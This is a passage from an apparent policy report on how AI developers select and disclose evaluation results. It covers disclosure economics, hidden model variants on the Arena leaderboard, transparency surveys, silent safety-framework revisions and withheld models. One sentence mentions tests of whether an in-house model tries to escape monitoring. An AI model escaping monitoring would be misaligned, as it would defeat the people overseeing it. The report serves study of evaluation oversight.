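If the regulator knows N, it can correct for the selection. To keep an unsafe developer's overall chance of passing at 10% across ten tries, it can make the test hard enough that an unsafe model passes by luck only about 1% of the time. If the test gives numerical scores, the regulator can subtract the expected gain from selection. Selection may then even help. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection makes results more informative when the evaluator expects it and the noise is normal. The best of ten normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared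 with 1 for a single draw, so subtracting the expected gain of 1.54 leaves a more precise measurement.

A pass/fail test lacks this advantage, because everyone passes with enough tries. This is a problem because *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on markets where sellers choose their own tests, concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate them.

A developer could also have several auditors test the same model and publish only the most favorable report. Dranove and Jin cite an economic model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp in which this kind of selection biases published ratings even though every rating agency is unbiased.

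### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

One remedy for withholding is to make developers disclose every test they run, but they can comply by running fewer tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In a simple example of how this can happen, a firm doesn't know its quality, which could be anything from 0 to 1, but can find out with a test that costs 0.05.

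Suppose the law requires firms to publish whatever they find, with penalties heavy enough that nobody hides a result. Buyers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they value it at the average, 0.5. A firm that tests and publishes also gets 0.5 on average but pays 0.05 for the test, so no firm tests.

Without the law, a firm can test and hide a bad result. It then receives either a price equal to its true quality or t, the price buyers pay a firm that publishes nothing, whichever is higher. This averages (1 + t²)/2, compared with t if the firm doesn't test. The difference is (1 − t)²/2, which is at least 0.125 because t is never more than 0.5. That exceeds the cost of the test, so every firm tests. Buyers realise this, so no firm can plausibly claim to have no results, and unravelling leads all but the worst to publish. The voluntary rule therefore produces complete testing and almost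 complete disclosure, neither of which the mandatory rule achieves.

The voluntary rule isn't necessarily better, because all those firms paid for tests that, in this example, only changed who got which price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that is mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the item sold. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society is better off if sellers must disclose it.

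Information about danger is valuable because people can use it to avoid harm. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can investigate the risks of their products and, in the first version of the model, don't have to pay for the harm they cause. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure. But firms investigate more when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure could be better overall.

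The deterrent effect arises only if the firm is free not to test and the regulator treats an untested product as average. A regulator can often change these conditions. A law that requires testing as well as disclosure removes most of the problem. If the regulator treats an untested model as dangerous, a developer has a reason to test even when it must publish the result.

A disclosure rule discourages testing only if developers also have little use for the result. They run many capability tests to compare training methods or to advertise a model, and would probably continue under any disclosure rule. A test of whether an in-house model tries to escape monitoring has less commercial value and could produce an embarrassing answer, so a disclosure rule is more likely to discourage it. California's requirement to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use could have some of this effect,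 although large developers must also follow a safety framework that covers those risks.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* extends the theory to owners who know more than buyers even before they investigate. Mandatory disclosure gives the ideal outcome when both sides start out equally informed, but not when the owner starts out knowing more, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure is then better. AI developers nearly always start out knowing more, because they have watched the model during training.

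*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that may be caught and fined if it conceals information. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to search less for information.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a version of the same trade-off for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers may be more willing to host a review if nothing about it becomes public, but outsiders then can't judge how thorough it was, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix what the evaluators found. One of the paper's suggestions is to give developers a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

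Sending the full results only to a regulator bound to confidentiality would make bad results less embarrassing, but a developer that fears the regulator itself would still be tempted not to test for problems.

### How people respond to silence and selection

Unravelling needs readers who assume the worst about missing results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this with a game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. When asked about their beliefs, senders on average correctly predicted how receivers would react.

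*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared hiding evidence with picking the best of it. In the experiment, 414 students in New York played 30 rounds, and the analysis used the last 15. In each round an urn was red or yellow with equal probability and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds; in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one of these balls, or up to three in other sessions. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers when it was more accurate.

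When senders had only as many balls as they could show, they showed about two thirds of them. Receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of red by 10 points in the one-ball game and 15 points in the three-ball game. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost never stayed silent. They mostly showed their best balls, and receivers again overestimated the chance of red, by 5 to 12 points on average.

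Receivers made some allowance for selection. Those who saw a single A put the chance that the urn was red at 82% when it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% when the sender had 50 to choose from. If every sender had shown the best ball, the correct estimate with 50 draws would have been close to 50%, because 50 draws from a yellow urn almost always include an A. The correct estimate was slightly higher because a minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn. In the game with three balls chosen from 50, these senders earned an average of 51 points a round, while those who showed their best balls earned 65.

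The researchers used the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate to measure how much receivers learned. When the sender showed three balls, the correlation was 0.59 if the sender had only those three and 0.62 if the sender had 10, so a moderate amount of choice did no damage. With 50 balls to choose from, it fell to 0.15, and most of the information was lost.

This is discouraging for rules that require developers to publish a report but let them choose its contents. Farina and colleagues point out that forcing senders to show exactly three balls would change almost nothing when they have 50, because they already show three. Even in the one-ball game, where hiding was common, they estimated by simulation that compulsory disclosure would raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.34 at most. In their theory, the receiver always benefits when senders must show more of what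 they have. But a receiver can absorb or verify only a limited amount, and an institute with a few dozen testers would reach that limit quickly.

The students also knew exactly how many balls the sender had. A regulator usually doesn't know how many tests a developer ran, so it might do worse than the students did, though it has more expertise and more at stake, which should help.

Partial reports seem especially effective at making people less suspicious. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose one attribute or two. Senders with two attributes expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious of the other, so they disclosed more bad news, but receivers did not become more suspicious. An AI developer that publishes a thorough section on hacking and leaves out biological weapons may therefore attract less suspicion than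 the theory predicts.

The film industry provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios normally show films to critics before release but sometimes withhold one, a practice known as a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those with cold openings earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than comparable films. Audiences also tended to find these films disappointing, which suggests that some people bought tickets without realising why there were no reviews.

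In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo further analysed films from 2000 to 2009. They ranked the films by critics' scores, which for withheld films appeared a few days after release. Withheld films ranked on average 32 percentile points below the others. Studios withheld about 6% of films up to 2005 and about 18% afterwards. A model in which many moviegoers think only a step or two ahead fitted the data better than one in which everyone reasons perfectly. The later rise in withholding may mean that studios were learning to take advantage of these moviegoers.

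The studios chose which films to withhold, and they may have picked ones that would have done well without reviews anyway. The researchers controlled for budget, advertising, genre and the number of cinemas, but they warn that they haven't shown withholding caused the extra revenue.

Unlike moviegoers, who find out afterwards whether a film was bad, a regulator that never receives a test result may never learn what it missed. It therefore gets little of the feedback that made players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues more suspicious.

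Research on AI disclosure has only just begun. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants choose in each of ten rounds whether to hand a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality, some saw an accuracy score for each system, and one group saw both that score and a score for the quality of the system's data. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of such systems. Those who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58% of decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time.

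The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer chooses to disclose the flattering score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to that question by simulating AI developers, evaluators and regulators. As future work, it proposes letting the simulated regulator force developers to reveal internal test results, or check later whether they kept their safety commitments.

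## Private testing on public leaderboards

Outsiders almost never know how many variants a developer tested before choosing one, but they managed a rough count on one public website. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. It has no legal powers, and its main ranking measures what people like rather than what is dangerous. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and AI companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. Developers therefore have a reason to be selective about what they submit. Unlike most regulators, Arena's operators can see every variant a developer tries on their site.

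### How votes become scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting. A visitor types a question, and the site picks two unnamed models to answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

Simply averaging each model's wins would penalise models that faced strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ, such that

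P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them into points:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

Excluding ties, a model with a 50-point lead should win 57% of votes against the lower-scoring model. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

These scores are estimates. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a score based on n votes against similar opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. That error is large compared with the gaps between models near the top of the table. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in 58% of votes, which implies a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

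### Counting the hidden variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, first posted in April 2025, draws on about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Because Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, the researchers also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves.

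After 5,864 of these encounters, the researchers had identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from university labs. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Asking a model who made it is not very reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Llama models are also free to download, so another company's model built on one might name Meta as its maker. The model code-named "kronus" identified itself as Meta's 73 times, but seven of the 27 variants were attributed to Meta based on a total of only 18 answers. The program could also have missed variants, and 14 code names remained unidentified. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply, so it is probably about right.

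The researchers never saw the private scores, so the count shows how many chances Meta had to pick a good score but not how much it gained from them.

### How much a developer gains

*The Leaderboard Illusion* originally used a simulation to estimate a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. A May 2025 revision changed the estimate to about 50 points for twenty variants, but a summary box still gives the old figure. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with neither number in its abstract. The 50-point figure is the better one to use because the revision explains how the researchers calculated it.

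LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants' scores would vary. This is correct. By the usual best-of-N arithmetic, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 from twenty requires about 27. The simulation can't show how much a developer's final candidates actually differ.

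The two sides are much closer on how much of the gain comes from luck alone. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates an expected gain of 17.7 points. That figure comes from an approximation that runs a little high, and a more exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena's estimate is about 11.

With 3,000 votes per variant, about 47 points of the simulated 50-point gain would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants, and only about 3 from luck. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, whereas the researchers call the entire gain a bias.

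LMArena has the better argument about which model voters prefer, because the 47 points would remain after a new round of voting. But people also use the ranking to compare companies. The researchers showed in a second simulation that a developer with twenty tries can outrank one that has better models on average but only one try. Even the 11 points that LMArena considers minimal could be worth three or four places near the top.

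### Two copies of the same model

The researchers also tested the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena they were identical. They submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B as well, both of which had been serious candidates for release.

| Submission | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
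|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena complained that the original paper left out the error margins LMArena had supplied. It pointed out that the ranges for the identical copies overlap, so the scores are no evidence that one is better. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four.

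But the researchers already knew that neither copy was better. They ran the experiment to show that a developer could keep the luckier score, and it did. It doesn't reliably show how large the advantage is, because it was a single try with a fairly lucky result. With margins of error this wide, keeping the higher score from two identical copies should gain a developer about 6 points on average.

The ranges for the two 32B versions also overlap slightly, but the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one to the other. The researchers describe these scores as the "extreme ends" of what they obtained, so the gap may be larger than is typical.

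Hays and colleagues give firmer support for the general point by proving that, under certain conditions, a developer can improve its chance of coming first by submitting copies of a model, because each copy is another chance at a high score. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few copies. Arena did not allow tied ranks at the time of their study, so even a lead well within the margin of error decided which model ranked higher. Their proof covers copies that stay on the public leaderboard, but a developer that tests privately can also hide the low scores.

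Top leaderboard scores would be somewhat inflated even if nobody tested privately. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking models by noisy scores tends to overstate the performance of the top models, because lucky scores push models up the ranking. A lower score when a leading model is retested is therefore not enough to show that its developer hid other variants.

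### Was private testing open to everyone?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also accuses Arena of giving a few developers preferential treatment under an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test any number of variants if the site had capacity. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested.

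Both accounts could be true if few developers knew about a service that was formally open to all. The paper reports that Cohere had never tested privately before this study. In its reply, LMArena promised a policy that would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear.

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. The study began after they noticed that one of these models was appearing in fewer votes than rival models. The authors disclose all this, and readers can assess most of their evidence without trusting their motives. Arena has an interest too, since it needs developers to keep submitting models.

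One disagreement, over the share of data that open models receive, is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper gives another 29.7% for models such as Llama that anyone can download under more restrictive licences, for a total of 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

The dispute over training data matters more, because private testing also gives developers real users' questions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. To test how useful this data might be, the researchers trained three versions of a model with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions, the version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version trained on 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a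 general knowledge test, did not improve.

The paper originally described this as a 112% relative gain on the "arena distribution". LMArena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the answers. The NeurIPS abstract now specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard. The result is still reasonable evidence that a developer could use private testing to tailor a model to Arena, and fresh votes on Arena would not expose the tailoring.

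### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its models, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena leaderboard. The ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download.

Arena said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results so that people could check them. It also said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and change its policies.

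Testing 27 variants and ranking a different version from the one released are separate problems. Even if Meta had tested only one variant, Maverick's rank would have misled people who downloaded the public version. More votes on the experimental version would only have measured the wrong model more precisely, so Arena had to test the public version.

### What Arena's rules now prevent

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026, deals more thoroughly with swapped models than with private selection.

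| Rule | What it prevents | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model | Openly ranking a special version, as Meta did | Test a model anonymously without giving this confirmation |
| Arena removes an early-listed model if the released version turns out to differ | Keeping a rank that another version earned | Keep the rank if nobody notices the difference |
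| A score from private testing stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release | Presenting a lucky score as final | Pick the variant that Arena's voters like best |
| A developer cannot stop the testing of a public model, and Arena publishes the score | Withdrawing a public model when early votes go badly | Withdraw an unreleased model |
| A ranked model must stay available for at least 30 days | Taking the model away as soon as it has a rank | Replace it later |
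| Developers may privately test several variants | Nothing | Release the best and leave the others unmentioned |

The written confirmation would probably have covered Maverick if Meta had used the early-release route. The confirmation makes it harder for a developer to excuse a mismatch as a misunderstanding, but the policy doesn't specify how Arena would discover one. Developers may also choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so the same model could behave differently on Arena and elsewhere.

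The rule on fresh votes now applies to any model that went through anonymous testing, whereas the version LMArena proposed in 2025 applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. How well the rule removes lucky gains depends on what Arena does with the old votes, which the policy does not specify. Suppose a model gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 private votes and then receives 2,000 fresh ones. The expected lucky gain disappears if Arena discards the old votes, but nearly 7 of the 11 points remain if it pools them with the new ones.

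*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The 2026 policy includes neither change. Arena still gives private results only to the developer, so readers can't tell whether a new model was the only candidate tested or the best of 27.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, offer a way to judge a ranking without knowing how many variants the developer tested. For a given lead, they calculate how many hidden variants the developer could have tested before the lead stopped being good evidence of an advantage. That limit depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies provide fewer chances for a lucky score. Under their illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

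Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different ranking that uses fixed test questions. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to count as evidence even if nobody had hidden anything. The top model's lead passed an ordinary statistical test, but it would not be significant if the model had been selected from 27 variants, unless those variants were very similar. Yang and Chen don't claim that any such selection took place there.

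They recommend that leaderboards ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record showing that it fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. Arena could supply much of this from its own records, though these would not include variants that a developer tested only in-house.

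## Surveys of what developers publish and leave out

Outsiders can't count a company's safety tests the way Arena can count variants on its site, so researchers use checklists instead. They decide what a good report should contain, read what developers have published, and record which items are missing.

A missing item is good evidence that the developer didn't publish it where the researchers looked, but much weaker evidence that the developer didn't do the work, since the company may have kept the result private or shared it with a government in confidence. Researchers also can't find omissions that their checklist doesn't cover.

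### Scoring whole companies

The broadest survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its risk tests when it releases a model. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame was reporting its results in October 2026 in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

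The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

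The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into taking part. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers gathered themselves.

Most companies publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will score too high.

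The index covers only each company's flagship model. A company could earn all 100 points without publishing any tests of the models it uses in-house, and no indicator covers tests that a company ran but did not publish.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades companies partly on information they provide themselves. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey for the July 2026 edition, which ranked nine companies. All four finished in the bottom five. Mistral came last and said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. Not answering probably lowered these companies' scores, much as the theory of unravelling would predict, but readers can't tell from the ranking whether a company has poor safety practices or just ignores questionnaires.

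### Tracing a safety report to the model in use

Abraham and Bucknall looked for information that would connect a safety report to the model customers are using. Their 29 questions cover matters such as version names, change logs, notice before a model is retired, and whether the company repeats its safety tests after an update. Nine companies that sell access to their own models averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

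They also took each company's most recent safety report and tried to establish a chain of custody, a checkable link from the published results to the model on sale. This took three steps:

1. Check that the report names the exact snapshot the company tested, using a name that can't later point to a different one.
2. Check that customers can still use that snapshot.
3. Check that the report describes the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

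OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. Programmers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which snapshots OpenAI tested, so an auditor can't match the published scores to a particular one.

Anthropic came closest to a complete chain by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, which customers can use under a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall still didn't count the chain as complete, because customers have only Anthropic's word that the name is accurate. Outsiders can't check that the model, its standing instructions and its filters match those tested.

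That standard is demanding, and the finding that no company meets it depends on how strictly one applies it. The study's scoring notes require only that public information connect the model on sale to a particular safety evaluation, and Anthropic arguably met that requirement. A safer conclusion is that eight of the nine companies don't name the snapshot they tested, and the ninth names it but offers no proof that it is the one in use.

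One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies again, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, for the companies that document changes in a model's behaviour. But the researchers fixed the questions before scoring began, and whenever all nine companies got a zero, they searched for counterexamples. The findings that apply to all nine are therefore more reliable than the ranking. Meta's low score may be partly due to its service having a waiting list during some of the study, which made it harder to inspect.

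Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, and six compare the results of successive versions, so the missing links don't mean that these companies skip safety testing.

Customers can also reach many of these models through other companies' servers, where the models may behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven of these hosts on four further questions, and six got three points. Of the seven, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Test results from the developer's own service may therefore not apply to the same model on a host.

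Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by testing the models themselves, including with statistical tests that check whether a model has changed. But six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking in their terms of service or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard with 22 points, prohibits benchmarking.

### What the published tests leave out

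A report can name the right snapshot and still reveal too little about the tests. STREAM is a 2025 checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies helped develop it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

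For each test, the researchers marked every applicable item on the checklist as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two of them usually did this separately, and then all three discussed any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. One or more of the three reports at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 items. None satisfied the other seven, which included giving a sample question and fully describing how the testers had prompted the model.

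Leaving out a comparison can make a worrying result look unremarkable. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

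The choice of test version can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. The test's makers recommend a harder version that requires finding every correct choice, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers published this recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it. But the report didn't warn readers that the easier version might not show a difference between the two models.

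More broadly, critics complain that the scores in these reports often look alarming, yet developers conclude, without explaining why, that their models aren't too dangerous. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have shown that the models could already do so.

Reed and colleagues' findings support this criticism. None of the three companies stated concretely which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but not how it would combine them into an overall judgement. OpenAI had some internal thresholds. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but recommend that developers publish in advance a rough set of results that would indicate higher risk than expected.

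They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed and called for more comparisons as new models come out. No one seems to have published such a comparison of 2026 reports.

STREAM assesses how well a developer describes the tests in its report, so a developer loses no points for leaving out an entire test with a bad result.

The same problem arises when developers test a model only before or only after adding safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, read six developers' safety documents to see which results they reported.

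| Developer and models | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | Brief results only |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Google's omission mattered because customers could train Gemini 1.5 further on data of their choice, which made its safeguards easy to remove. Google had published no results on what the model could do without them. Outside testers mostly couldn't provide those results, because they too had usually tested models with the safeguards in place.

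The review had no scoring system and relied only on the researchers' reading of each document. It also covers long-outdated models, so it is weak evidence about what developers report today.

The documentation for models that anyone can download can be even less detailed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, an August 2026 study of this documentation, found that safety sections often contain general warnings that a model may produce harmful content but don't explain how the developer tested for it. The amount of documentation was almost unrelated to a model's popularity and depended more on its developer.

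### Asking about unreported tests

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist that includes questions about unreported tests. One is whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. Another is what prevented publication and how the developer or tester deals with the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results go unpublished.

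There is little sign that anyone answers the two questions about unreported tests. The researchers built a public website that collects results for 5,816 models on 635 standard tests, but they mostly limited it to information already in published material because they thought people wouldn't adopt a system that made them fill in many new fields. Their main findings include no answers to either question. The website has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, but it was empty throughout the collection.

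An answer would be useful even though outsiders couldn't easily check it, because a false denial would give a whistleblower or a regulator a specific claim to disprove.

The website also shows that published scores are rarely checked, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test. Of the 181 sets of comparable results from several organisations, 94 had differences above the researchers' 5% threshold. For the 180 pairings that both developers and outside testers had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and outside testers supplied about 17%. Some of these gaps may exist because the website's software missed settings that a developer published elsewhere.

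### Counting unannounced changes to safety promises

Outsiders can count omissions much more precisely when a developer revises its safety framework, which sets out what dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Large developers publish these frameworks, usually with a summary of the changes in each revision. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them and find changes the summary left out.

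In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if, for example, it altered the scope of a commitment, the threshold for action or the strength of the obligation. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's summary would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

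Eight of the revisions came with a summary. In these eight, developers did not specifically announce 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For just over half of the 252, the developer had mentioned the general area but not the specific change. If those count as announced, the unannounced share falls to 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no summary for any of them.

Of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, 70% went unannounced, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, OpenAI's early framework included a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version replaced this promise with a clause on outside evaluation that left the decision to OpenAI. None of the twelve items in that version's summary mentioned the change.

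Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes failed Zhu's stricter test.

These percentages depend on difficult judgements. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. AI models from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, helped with the initial coding and carried out the later reliability checks. On a sample of 50 items, two other models agreed with Zhu only moderately about which changes the developers had announced, but their overall rates were similar, at 52% and 55% compared with Zhu's 58%. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the main figure from 64% to 49%.

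Zhu doesn't claim that developers meant to hide anything. The people who write the summaries may be more interested in new measures than in old promises. But the omissions matter for oversight because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer removes a promise to run a test and the summary doesn't mention it, a regulator who reads only the summary may keep expecting a result that the developer no longer has to produce.

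### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants to have the tools audited for bias every year and post a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The missing reports are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

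That is less than 5%, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer that treats a tool's score as one factor among many can conclude that it is exempt and doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which nobody outside these companies knows. If it covered 30 of them, the 18 audits would mean that 60% complied. If it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. The same problem arises with AI developers that calculate their own training totals.

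New York City's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. But the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to their December 2025 report.

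## Reported cases of models withheld from testers

Published documents can't show whether a developer privately gave a model to a government tester, so the evidence comes from individual cases, several of which journalists uncovered. The best-documented case began in September 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute did not get Anthropic's newest model.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

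Until then, the institute had received Anthropic's strongest models early. In April it published its tests of Mythos Preview, which completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, the first model to complete it at all. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before release. The transcript is in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

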